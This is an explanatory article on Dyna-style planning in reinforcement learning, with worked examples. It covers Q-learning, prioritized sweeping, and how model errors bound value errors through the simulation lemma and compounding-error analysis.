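# Dyna-Style Planning with Learned Models: How It Works, Why It Depends on Model Accuracy, and the Responses to Its Critics

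## What must a reader know about reinforcement learning and learned models?

Richard Sutton proposed Dyna in 1990 as a design for reinforcement learning agents, which are computer programs that learn by trial and error. A Dyna agent learns from acting in its environment. It also uses that experience to fit a model, a function that predicts what each action will lead to, and learns from transitions that the model generates. This lets the agent learn more from each real step. But a learned model is rarely exact, and the agent learns from the model's errors as readily as from its correct predictions.

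Both the appeal and the difficulty of Dyna-style planning depend on how reinforcement learning agents estimate the value of an action, so this section covers those estimates before learned models.

### States, actions and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward as it acts and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. It sees how much reward follows its actions, but nobody tells it which action was correct.

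Reinforcement learning problems are usually described mathematically as Markov decision processes. For example, a robot might move around a warehouse floor divided into squares. The *state* $s$ is the square the robot occupies, and the *actions* $a$ are its possible moves. The *transition probabilities* $p(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of each next state $s'$. On a slippery floor, "north" might move the robot one square north nine times in ten and leave it where it was the tenth time. The *reward* $r$ might be 1 on reaching the loading dock and 0 otherwise. The *discount* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters.

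The quantity the agent tries to maximise is the expected *return*, the discounted sum of future rewards:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step from now adds 0.81 to the return. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The *action-value function* $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. An agent that knows the best achievable action values, $q_*$, can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in its current state, without looking ahead.

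These optimal values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

$$q_*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} q_*(S', a')\right]$$

The value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. A *Bellman update* replaces the estimate of an action's value with this sum, computed from current estimates.

### Q-learning and bootstrapping

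An agent usually does not know the transition probabilities, so it cannot compute that expectation. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, uses single observed transitions instead. The agent keeps a table $Q$ of estimates. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

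The expression $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the *target*, a new estimate of the action's value. The whole bracket is the *temporal-difference error*, the difference between the target and the old estimate. The *step size* $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the target.

Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next state is 5, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The target is then $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$, and the new estimate is $2 + 0.1 \times (5.5 - 2) = 2.35$.

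The 5 in that sum is itself an estimate. Updating one value estimate towards a target that contains another is called *bootstrapping*. It lets the agent learn after every step without waiting for the final outcome, but it also spreads errors. If the true value of the next state is 0, the update has carried some of the error in the 5 into the estimate for the state before it, and later updates will spread it further.

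The maximum in the target adds its own upward bias. If ten actions are all worth 0 but their estimates are noisy, some estimates land above 0, and the maximum picks one of those. When the values are stored in a table, these errors eventually disappear, because Q-learning converges to the optimal values provided every state–action pair keeps receiving updates and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. To keep trying every action, agents commonly act at random a small fraction of the time and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated value.

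### Networks in place of tables

A table works for a few thousand states but not for camera images, because the agent will almost never see the same state twice. *Function approximation* replaces the table with a function, nowadays usually a neural network, that takes the state as input and returns the value estimates. The function has far fewer adjustable weights than there are states, so each weight affects the estimates for many states. An update in one state can therefore improve the estimates for similar states, which is how the agent generalises, but it can also make the estimates for other states worse.

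A small example has two states, A and B, with estimated values $w$ and $2w$, where $w$ is a single learned weight. All rewards are 0, so both true values are 0, but $w$ starts at 10. The agent moves from A to B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target for A is $0.9 \times 20 = 18$, so the error is 8, and a step size of 0.1 raises $w$ to 10.8. This also raises B's estimate from 20 to 21.6, although the agent learned nothing about B. If the agent keeps repeating this update, the error grows (to 8.64 on the next step) and $w$ increases without limit.

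This normally doesn't happen because an agent that reaches B also leaves it. Suppose the episode ends after B with reward 0. The update at B then moves the estimate of 21.6 toward a target of 0, which lowers $w$ to 6.48, well below its starting value. So the estimates stay stable as long as the agent updates A and B about as often as it visits them.

*Off-policy learning* removes that safeguard. An off-policy method learns about one policy from data that another policy generated. Q-learning is off-policy because its target assumes the next action with the highest estimated value, while the agent gathering the data sometimes acts at random. Off-policy methods let an agent learn from old data or from another agent's data, but the mix of states in that data may differ from the mix that the learned policy would visit. Researchers call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and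 off-policy learning the "deadly triad". An agent that uses only two of them can avoid instability, but with all three the weights can grow without bound. For linear value estimates, *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) traces this divergence to a mismatch between the distribution of states that the updates sample and the dynamics of the problem. Divergence is not certain, and many successful agents use all three.

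Many of those agents also use *experience replay*, which Long-Ji Lin described in 1992. The agent stores each real transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and reuses it in later updates. DQN, the DeepMind agent that learned Atari video games from the screen image, applies Q-learning to transitions from such a buffer. The number of updates per real step is the *replay ratio*. Replay is off-policy because the stored transitions come from earlier versions of the policy. It also takes little compute, which makes it the obvious alternative to a learned model.

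When actions are continuous, as with the torques on a robot's joints, finding the action with the highest value is hard. Designers then often train two networks, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates their value, and adjust the actor towards actions with higher estimated values.

### One-step models

Real experience is often an agent's scarcest resource. A robot can collect data only as fast as its motors move, wears out its parts, and can break things while it is still learning. Simulating a transition takes only computation, so an agent that can generate its own transitions can use computation in place of some real experience.

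A *one-step model* is a function that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a next state. In chess, the rules supply a perfect model. When no model is given, the agent has to learn one by ordinary supervised learning. Each real transition is a training example, with the state and action as the input and the observed reward and next state as the correct output. The transitions an agent observes by acting are called *real experience*, and those the model produces are called *simulated experience*.

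When an action can have several outcomes, a designer has to decide what the model should return. *Planning with Expectation Models* (Wan, Abbas and colleagues, 2019) compares three options.

- A *distribution model* returns the probability of every possible next state and reward. It leaves nothing out, but it can be enormous. If 100 numbers describe a state, the mean of the next state is 100 numbers, the second moment is a 100-by-100 matrix and the third has a million entries. In practice designers assume a convenient shape such as a Gaussian.
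- A *sample model* returns one possible outcome, drawn at random with roughly the right probability. Its output is no bigger than a state. The cost is noise, since planning needs many draws to get a fair picture of what might happen.
- An *expectation model* returns the average next state and the average reward. It is compact, it has no randomness, and it is the easiest of the three to learn. It also discards information. If two features each appear half the time but never together, the average records the two halves and loses the "never together".

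How much that loss matters depends on the value function. Suppose the warehouse robot skids into a left bay at position −1 or a right bay at position +1 with equal probability, and the bays are worth 4 and 8. The average outcome is position 0, which may be the pillar between them. If the value estimate is a linear function of position, it assigns 6 to position 0, which is also the average of 4 and 8, so planning with the average state gives the right answer. Wan and colleagues prove that with a linear value function, an expectation model gives the same policy-evaluation update as the full distribution model. With a nonlinear one, the equality usually fails, and position 0 can get a value unrelated to the value of either bay. Van Hasselt and colleagues add that an average state may not be a possible state, and feeding it back into the model for a second step can then produce nonsense.

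Planning with an expectation model can produce wrong Q-learning targets even when action values are linear. *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (2021) shows that such planning must update state values rather than action values. Suppose that for the skidding robot, "turn left" is worth 10 in the left bay and 0 in the right bay, and "turn right" is worth the reverse. A robot that can see which bay it has reached always gets 10. But an expectation model predicts the average position, where each turn is worth 5. The maximum over actions is then 5, so the Q-learning target is half of what it should be.

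The form of the model matters too, because even the best model of a given form can lead to badly wrong values. In a two-state example with a single feature, Wan and colleagues fitted the best possible linear expectation model and evaluated a policy with it. The value function's one weight settled at 0.953, whereas learning directly from the real data gave 8.89. In the ideal case, a nonlinear expectation model gives the same answer as the real data, as long as planning starts from states in the proportions in which they occur in that data.

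### Two ways to plan

*Planning* has many meanings in artificial intelligence. The useful one for Dyna comes from van Hasselt and colleagues, who apply the word to any algorithm that uses extra computation, without new data, to improve its predictions or behaviour. They use *learning* for updates that depend on newly observed experience. By this definition, replay is a kind of planning.

An agent with a model can plan at two different times. In *decision-time planning*, it uses the model to search ahead from its current state, often through a *rollout*, a sequence of simulated transitions in which each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. It compares the results, acts, and typically discards the computed values. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives as examples MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari,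 and PlaNet, an agent that learns its model from images. In *background planning*, the agent uses simulated experience to improve a stored value function or policy for many states at once, mostly states it is not in. Choosing an action is then a quick lookup. Dyna uses background planning. In its simplest version, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it in current notation, planning is the ordinary Q-learning update applied to transitions from the model.

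The practical trade-off between decision-time and background planning is mostly about time. A chess program can spend seconds or minutes on a move, while a controller that must respond in milliseconds is better off planning in advance. The two styles also respond differently to a wrong model. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how for the simplest case, where both values and model are tables. Their decision-time planner takes a fixed starting policy and improves it by one step in each state it meets. Their background planner computes the policy that is optimal according to the model, so its policy always does at least as well when both are evaluated in the model. The same holds in the real environment if the model ranks the two policies correctly, but if the model reverses their order, the decision-time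 planner's policy is at least as good.

Alver and Precup reach a different conclusion for modern versions that use neural networks. In their small illustrative experiments, decision-time planning matched or beat background planning, both when the agent learned its model as it went and when the task changed afterwards. One reason they give is that the modern decision-time agents they studied update their value estimates from real experience only. A Dyna agent also updates its estimates from simulated experience, so the model's errors can end up in the values it uses to choose actions.

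## How does a Dyna agent work, step by step?

In 1990 the two main ways to compute good behaviour were dynamic programming and Q-learning. Dynamic programming finds the optimal policy by sweeping Bellman updates over a task's states, but it needs a complete model first. Q-learning works without a model but learns little from each real step. *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) combined the two in a single process that runs alternately on the world and on a learned model of it.

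In *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning and Reacting* (Sutton, 1991), "reacting" refers to how the agent picks its actions, without stopping to plan between perceiving a state and acting in it.

The agent plans in whatever time remains. *Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping* (Sutton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2012) describes two ideas behind the design. The first is that planning, acting and learning all run continually, without waiting for each other, and the designer sets how much of each time step goes to each. The second is that planning is learning from simulated data. The agent applies an ordinary learning rule, such as Q-learning, to simulated transitions as if they had happened.

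### The Dyna-Q loop

Dyna-Q is the version that uses Q-learning. In its simplest form the values sit in a table with one entry for each state–action pair. The model is a second table, which holds the reward and next state that last followed each pair. For every real step the agent does the following:

1. It looks up the values for its current state $s$ and takes an action $a$, usually the one with the highest value and occasionally a random one. It receives a reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$.
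2. It applies the Q-learning update to this real transition.
3. It writes $r$ and $s'$ into the model's entry for $(s,a)$.
4. It makes $N$ planning updates. For each one it picks a state it has visited before and an action it has tried there, reads the reward and next state from the model, and applies the update of step 2 to that simulated transition.

Then it starts again from $s'$. The number $N$ is the planning ratio, and with $N = 0$ the agent behaves exactly like a Q-learner. A table that stores only the last outcome of each state-action pair is enough when that outcome is always the same. If outcomes vary, the model has to count what followed each pair so that it can return each next state about as often as it really occurs.

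A corridor with three squares and a goal shows what step 4 adds. The agent starts in S0 and walks right through S1 and S2 to the goal. It gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 for every other move. All values start at 0, the discount is 0.9, and the step size is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate with the target. The table gives the value of moving right in each square.

| | S0 | S1 | S2 |
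|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, after episode 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q-learning, after episode 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Q-learning, after episode 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Episode 1 plus two planning updates | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first episode, S1 is still worth 0 when the agent leaves S0, so the target for S0 is $0 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0$. The target for S1 is also 0. Only the last move brings a reward, so only S2 changes. Each later episode carries the value back one square.

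Yet after one episode the agent has already seen every transition it needs. Its updates from the first two changed no values because it had not yet reached the reward. A Dyna agent can simulate those transitions again with its model. A planning update at S1 gives $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and one at S0 then gives $0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. Neither update looks more than one step ahead, but the value of S0 now reflects a reward three steps away. Sutton called this *relaxation planning*, in which a series of shallow searches eventually gives the same result as a deep one. The agent can also stop planning at any point and keep what it has computed so far.

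### The version with a separate policy

The earliest maze results came from an algorithm related to Dyna-Q. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* calls it Dyna-AHC, after the adaptive heuristic critic, a learning method Sutton and colleagues developed in the 1980s. The longer 1990 paper calls it Dyna-PI, after policy iteration, the form of dynamic programming it approximates.

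Dyna-AHC learns two functions where Dyna-Q learns one: an evaluation function $e$, which gives the value of each state, and a policy, which gives the tendency to take each action there. Both learn from the same error, $r + \gamma e(s') - e(s)$. If the error is positive, the state turned out better than expected, so the agent raises the state's value and strengthens its tendency to repeat the action. If it is negative, the agent lowers both. The evaluation function tracks how good a state is under the agent's current behaviour, whereas Q-learning estimates the optimal values directly. Dyna-AHC is an early actor-critic method.

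Sutton wrote Dyna-AHC as one loop in which each pass is either real or hypothetical. A real pass starts from the agent's current state and also updates the model. A hypothetical pass starts from any chosen state and takes its outcome from the model. The remaining steps, including both learning rules, are the same in either case.

### The first maze

Sutton tested Dyna-AHC on a 6-by-9 grid with barriers, a start and a goal. The agent could move up, down, left or right, and stayed where it was if a move was blocked. It received a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 for every other move, and it returned to the start immediately after reaching the goal. For each real step, the agent took $k$ simulated steps, with $k$ set to 0, 10 or 100. Sutton averaged the results for each setting over 100 runs.

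All three agents shortened their paths over time, but the planning agents did so much faster. The agent with $k = 100$ simulated steps per real step had generally found the best path by its fourth trip. Sutton also printed the policies halfway through the second trip. The agent without planning had learned only one useful move, the last before the goal, because each trip adds only one step to its policy. The $k = 100$ agent had also learned only that move on the first trip, but halfway through the second it had good moves across much of the maze.

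The maze favored planning, though, because the same move always gave the same result, so a table could record it perfectly after one try. Whatever the agent learned from simulated steps was correct. Part of the gap also comes from one-step updating. A method that passes a reward several steps back along the path just taken would have learned more from the first trip without any model. The experiment still shows that an agent with an accurate model can learn faster by doing more computation. At $k = 100$ it made 101 updates for every one that the plain learner made.

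### How much to plan

The planning ratio is the first of four choices that the designer of a Dyna agent has to make. Time limits the ratio because the agent must fit its planning updates between actions. The information in the model also limits how much planning is useful. In the corridor, two well-chosen updates are enough, and further planning changes nothing until the agent sees something new. More generally, as the number of simulated transitions grows, Dyna's results approach those of dynamic programming on the learned model, under conditions that Sutton and colleagues leave to the earlier literature. Once the results match, more planning has no benefit. If the model is wrong, the values settle on the solution for the model rather than for the real environment.

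Moore and Atkeson, in *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the returns from extra planning diminish. Their task, steering a rod around obstacles, had about 15,000 possible states. A Dyna agent with 100 planning updates per real step needed 55,000 real steps and 1,500 seconds to converge. With 2,000 updates per step, it needed 21,000 real steps but 2,900 seconds. Twenty times the planning per step saved about three fifths of the real data but took nearly twice as long. That may be worthwhile for a physical robot but not for a program that can collect data quickly.

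### Where to start: search control

Each planning update starts from a state and an action, and researchers call the rule that picks them *search control*. *Meta-Gradient Search Control* (2024) describes a strategy in general form as a probability distribution over state–action pairs, where more probable pairs get more planning updates. The simplest case is Dyna-Q's rule of drawing at random from remembered pairs.

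When the agent draws remembered pairs at random, most updates change nothing. After the first episode in the corridor, the agent remembers three pairs, and at any moment only one of them would change a value. It has to draw S1, and then S0 at some point after that. Two random updates are enough one time in nine, and the average is six. A corridor of $n$ squares takes $n(n-1)$ random updates on average, compared with $n-1$ in the right order. With 100 squares, that is 9,900 updates instead of 99.

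The right order runs backwards from whatever has just changed. Moore and Atkeson (1993), in *Prioritized Sweeping*, built an algorithm on this idea. It works as follows:

1. After each real transition, the agent updates the model's estimate of the transition probabilities and puts the state it has just left at the top of a queue.
2. It takes the top state off the queue and recomputes its value with a full Bellman update, averaging over every next state on record for each action.
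3. It notes the size of the change. Then it goes through the state's recorded *predecessors*, the states from which some action has led there. Each predecessor's priority is the probability of that transition multiplied by the size of the change. A predecessor joins the queue with this priority, or moves up if it was already there with a lower one.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has used its budget or the queue is empty, and then acts again.

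When the agent reaches the goal in the corridor, S2 goes to the top of the queue. Updating S2 changes its value from 0 to 1, so S1 joins the queue with priority 1. Updating S1 changes its value by 0.9, so S0 joins with priority 0.9, and updating S0 gives it a value of 0.81. S0 has no predecessors, so the queue is empty after three updates, all of them useful. A transition that closely matches the agent's expectations changes almost nothing, and the agent then uses its planning updates on older items still in the queue. Peng and Williams independently developed a very similar method and published it in *Efficient Learning and Planning Within the Dyna Framework* (1993).

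Moore and Atkeson compared prioritized sweeping with Dyna on mazes and on the rod task. They gave Dyna the same optimism about untried actions that prioritized sweeping used, since a Dyna agent with a weaker way of exploring never solved the rod task. Both methods got ten updates per real step in the mazes and 100 in the rod task. The table lists the number of real steps each method needed. For the mazes, this is the number of steps before 98% of later decisions were optimal.

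| Task | Optimistic Dyna | Prioritized sweeping |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, 15 states | 300 | 150 |
| Maze, 117 states | 900 | 1,200 |
| Maze, 605 states | 21,000 | 6,000 |
| Maze, 4,528 states | 245,000 | 59,000 |
| Maze, 4,528 states, half of all moves corrupted at random | 310,000 | 200,000 |
| Rod among obstacles | 55,000 | 14,000 |

Prioritized sweeping needed fewer real steps than Dyna on every task except the 117-state maze. On the two largest mazes and the rod task it needed about a quarter as many, but the advantage shrank when moves had random results. On the rod task it also took about a fifth of the time, 330 seconds against 1,500. Raising its limit from 100 updates to 2,000 only reduced the real steps from 14,000 to 13,500 and took no extra time, probably because the queue was already running empty.

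Working backwards requires knowing what leads to a state. The agent can record this in a table as it goes along. With camera images or joint angles, it would have to learn a second model that runs in reverse, which *Hill Climbing on Value Estimates for Search-control in Dyna* (2019) counts as a limitation. The reverse model would also have errors of its own. The paper instead proposes starting from some state and repeatedly shifting it in the direction that raises the estimated value, with some noise added. Planning then starts from the states along the climb, which lets value spread from high-value regions to the lower-value ones around them.

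Climbing towards high values also has a drawback, because once the agent has learned the values of the best states well, it will keep returning to them although there is little left to correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay* (2020) raises this objection and argues that such a method can end in a poor policy. Thirty years after the first Dyna papers, *Frequency-based Search-control in Dyna* (2020) still called search control the critical component of Dyna and relatively unexplored compared with the large literature on learning the model.

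### Does the starting point change the answer or only the speed?

With tables, search control affects only how fast the values converge, as long as every state-action pair keeps being updated. With function approximation, it may also affect whether they converge. In the previous section's two-state example, with estimates $w$ and $2w$, repeated updates at A alone drove $w$ to infinity. A planner that picks its own starting states could easily cause the same divergence.

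Sutton and colleagues proved that it does not in one important case. They take a linear value function and a linear model, where a matrix $F$ turns the features of a state into the expected features of the next one and a vector $b$ gives the expected reward. Both describe what happens under one fixed policy. If planning converges, it does so at

$$\theta = (I - \gamma F^{\top})^{-1} b$$

where $\theta$ holds the weights of the value function. The distribution of starting states does not appear in this formula. The planner can draw its starting points however it likes, provided they cover every direction in the space of features. For ordinary one-step updates the proof also requires that $F$ not stretch features (technically, that its numerical radius be at most 1).

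In the two-state example, the features are 1 for A and 2 for B, and the agent has seen A lead to B and B lead to the end, which has feature 0. The best linear fit to those two transitions is $F = 0.4$. Suppose the agent now plans from A alone, with $w = 10$. The model predicts a next feature of 0.4, which has a value of 4, so the target is $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$. With a step size of 0.1, $w$ falls to 9.36, and it keeps falling towards the true value of 0. The real transition from A had a target of 18 and pushed $w$ up. The model avoids this because $F$ was also fitted to the transition from B to the end. If the agent had only seen A lead to B, the fit would be $F = 2$, the condition would fail, and planning would diverge as before.

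When $F$ and $b$ are the least-squares fit to a set of real transitions, the result also equals what a standard least-squares method computes from the same transitions without a model, so planning adds no bias of its own. Sutton and colleagues used this freedom in choosing starting states to extend prioritized sweeping to linear values, working back from features instead of states. The guarantee covers only the evaluation of one policy, with a model that takes no action as input. It does not extend to neural networks, for which the choice of starting states may change the final values as well as how quickly planning reaches them.

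If the agent starts a simulated step from a remembered state and repeats the action it took there, the model has been trained on that pair. If it instead takes the action its current policy prefers, the model may have to predict the result of an action the agent has never tried there. The Dyna-Q agents of 1990 allowed this. They chose simulated actions at random, and by default their model predicted no reward and no movement for an untried action. In a variant meant for changing mazes, Sutton wanted a bonus for long-untried actions to spread through the values.

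### How far to simulate, and how much to trust it

The agents of 1990 took a single simulated step from each starting point, but an agent can also use longer rollouts. Holland, Talvitie and Bowling (2018), in *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces*, studied this choice on Atari games with a fixed number of model predictions per real step. With 100 predictions, an agent can run 100 rollouts of one step, ten of ten steps, or one of 100 steps.

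Holland and colleagues' agent began each rollout from one of its 10,000 most recent real states and chose actions with its current policy. One step from a remembered state tends to produce a transition much like those the agent already has. A longer rollout can reach unfamiliar states, because the policy has changed since the agent was last there and now leads it elsewhere. With an exact copy of the game as the model, one-step rollouts scored worst of the five shapes they tried on all six games. With a learned model, longer rollouts also accumulate errors, since small errors in each prediction become part of the input for the next. They therefore expected an intermediate length to work best.

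The last choice is the mix of real and simulated data in each training batch. Holland and colleagues put both kinds into one replay buffer and trained on random batches from it. At 100 simulated transitions per real one, about 99% of a typical batch comes from the model. The mix can be set separately from the planning ratio. Their agent trained once for every four transitions, real or simulated, so it made roughly 25 updates per real step. A designer could keep those 25 updates but draw half of each batch from real data. A larger real share gives the agent more chance to correct errors that the model introduced into its value estimates, but it reuses the same few real transitions more often.

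### What Sutton claimed for incorrect models

From the start, Sutton presented Dyna as a way to plan with incorrect models. The 1991 paper's abstract describes planning that can use the "ofttimes incorrect world models" that learning produces. Sutton also listed this ability among the results of the 1990 experiments, alongside the speed-up in the maze. He based this claim on two tests in which the maze changed after the agent had learned it, which made its previously correct model outdated.

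In the same paper, Sutton acknowledged that the tests were small. The states and actions were few enough to store in tables, and the agent could explore all of them. It always knew its exact state, search control was trivial, and every task ended at a goal. Sutton held that these limits applied to the results and not to the architecture, which could in principle use neural networks or other compact functions for its values and policy. The convergence theory covered only tables, but Sutton offered it as a foundation for experimenting with other methods.

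Later work could directly address search control and larger state spaces. The 1990 maze experiments leave more questions open about incorrect models. A wrong entry in a table misleads the agent about one action in one state, and the agent replaces the entry by trying that action once. A neural network that cannot represent the world exactly will be wrong in many places at once, and revisiting a state may not correct the error. The experiments did not use such a model, so they could not measure how these errors affect the agent.

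## How much can an inaccurate model cost in theory?

A Dyna agent that plans for long enough converges to the values that are correct for its model, so errors in the model become errors in the values. These value errors have a theoretical upper bound, but it is high. A model that misplaces half a percent of the transition probability can shift a value by a third of its possible range.

### The simulation lemma

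The basic result is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in their work on exploration. It compares a fixed policy's value in the real environment with its value in the model. The environment and the model have the same states, actions and rewards but different transition probabilities.

The lemma measures that difference with the *L1 distance*, the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted probabilities of each possible next state. Suppose "north" moves the warehouse robot one square with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in place, while the model puts those probabilities at 0.895 and 0.105. The distance is then 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01. Half of that, 0.005, is the amount of probability the model misplaces.

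Let $e$ be the largest such distance in any state. Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, so every value lies between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the return from collecting the highest reward on every step. Write $V$ for the policy's real values, $\hat V$ for its values in the model, and $P(s')$ and $\hat P(s')$ for the two probabilities of reaching $s'$ from state $s$ under the policy. The immediate rewards are equal and cancel, which leaves

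$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(P(s') - \hat P(s')\big)\, V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s')\,\big(V(s') - \hat V(s')\big)$$

The first sum is the cost of the model's error on this one step. At most $e/2$ of the probability goes to the wrong state, and no two states differ in value by more than $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so this part is at most $\gamma e R_{\max} / (2(1-\gamma))$. The second sum is an average of the same gap, one step later. If $D$ is the largest gap in any state, this part is at most $\gamma D$. For the worst state, then,

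$$D \le \frac{\gamma e R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D \le \frac{\gamma e R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.01$, the bound is $49.5\,R_{\max}$. The highest possible value is $100\,R_{\max}$, so an error of half a percent on each step could lead to a loss of about half the whole range.

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, here 100, is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. It appears twice because one wrong transition can lose the agent all its future reward and because the model can be wrong at every step. Errors in predicted rewards raise the bound much less. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the lemma with a reward term that contains the factor only once, so an error of $0.01\,R_{\max}$ in every reward adds at most $1\,R_{\max}$ to the bound.

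An agent that uses the model to choose a policy can lose twice as much, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the agent picks. With the numbers above, the chosen policy is guaranteed to fall short of the best one by at most $99\,R_{\max}$ out of a possible $100\,R_{\max}$, so the guarantee rules out very little.

All of this holds even when rollouts are short. A Dyna agent that simulates one step at a time from real states never feeds a prediction back into the model, but bootstrapping links these steps together, so the values still converge to ones the lemma covers.

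### Why the bound is usually loose

Part of the looseness is a counting error. In the lemma, the misplaced probability grows by $e/2$ on every step. At $e = 0.01$ that puts all of it in the wrong place by step 200, and more than all of it afterwards, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr count only the probability that is still in the right place, since that is all a new error can misplace. After $t$ steps the real and simulated distributions still overlap by at least $(1-e/2)^t$, which at step 200 is about 37%. For exact rewards this gives

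$$D \le R_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e/2)}\right)$$

In the example, the limit falls from $49.5\,R_{\max}$ to $33.1\,R_{\max}$. The difference is larger for worse models. At $e = 0.05$, the original lemma allows an error of $247.5\,R_{\max}$, more than twice the highest possible value, while the new bound allows $71.2\,R_{\max}$.

The new bound cannot be tightened without extra assumptions, because Lobel and Parr found a two-state world that reaches it exactly. In the real environment, the first state gives a reward of $R_{\max}$ at each step and always leads back to itself, so its value is $100\,R_{\max}$. In the model, each step from that state has a 0.5% chance of moving to a second state that gives no reward and has no exit, so the first state's value is only $66.9\,R_{\max}$.

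Only a very unusual model would do this much harm. Its error occurs on every step, always in the same direction, and permanently moves the agent from the best state to the worst. A typical error puts the warehouse robot one square away from its true position, where the value is nearly the same, and errors to the left and right on different steps may cancel. Even a large error in the values may not change which action is best if it raises or lowers all of them by about the same amount.

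The lemma also uses the largest error in any state, including states the policy never reaches. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that averages the error over the states and actions the policy visits in the model. Large errors in a corner of the warehouse that the simulated robot never enters then don't count. But real data may not cover the states that the simulated robot visits. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another version, which measures the error on the training data and adds a penalty for how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data. Later agents use short rollouts for similar reasons.

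L1 distance also does not account for how far apart two states are. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) gives the example of an environment that randomly adds or subtracts a number $c_1$ on each step and a model that adds or subtracts $c_2$. If $c_1$ is 1 and $c_2$ is 1.001, the model is excellent for almost any purpose. Yet it never predicts the exact next state, so its L1 distance from the environment is 2, the maximum, and the simulation lemma gives no useful guarantee. Robots usually face this problem because most have continuous positions and speeds.

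Lobel and Parr's result suggests that better proofs will not help much. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement has to come from changing what the model is trained to get right. Value-aware training takes up this idea.

### How errors grow along a rollout

For continuous states, Asadi, Misra and Littman replace L1 distance with the *Wasserstein distance*, the minimum average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example above, it is $|c_1 - c_2|$, or 0.001. For deterministic outcomes, it is the ordinary distance between the predicted state and the real one.

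We can use this measure to follow an error along a rollout. Let $\Delta$ be the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct input. After the first step, the input is no longer correct, and how much that matters depends on the *Lipschitz constant* $K$, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. Two billiard shots that differ slightly end up far apart after a few collisions, so $K$ is above 1. A pendulum with friction eventually hangs still no matter where it starts, so $K$ can be below 1.

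Suppose the simulated state is off by $\delta$. The next step stretches that gap to at most $K\delta$ and adds a new error of at most $\Delta$. Repeating this $n$ times from a correct start gives the bound that Asadi, Misra and Littman proved:

$$\delta_n \le \Delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1})$$

The table shows this limit for a one-step error of 0.01.

| Steps | K = 0.8 | K = 1 | K = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
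| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 455 |

This growth is called *compounding error*. The error levels off when $K$ is below 1 and grows exponentially when $K$ is above 1. The bound is sometimes exact. For example, the real environment might multiply the state by 1.2 at each step, while the model does the same but adds 0.01. If both start at 0, the real state stays at 0, but the simulated state reaches 0.26 after 10 steps and 1.87 after 20.

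The same approach gives a bound on values. If the reward changes by at most $K_R$ per unit of distance, and $\gamma K$ is below 1, then

$$|V(s) - \hat V(s)| \le \frac{\gamma K_R \Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $K_R = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, the limit is about 4.8 for $K = 0.8$ and 99 for $K = 1$, and there is no limit for $K = 1.2$. So the smoothness of the dynamics can matter more than the model's single-step accuracy.

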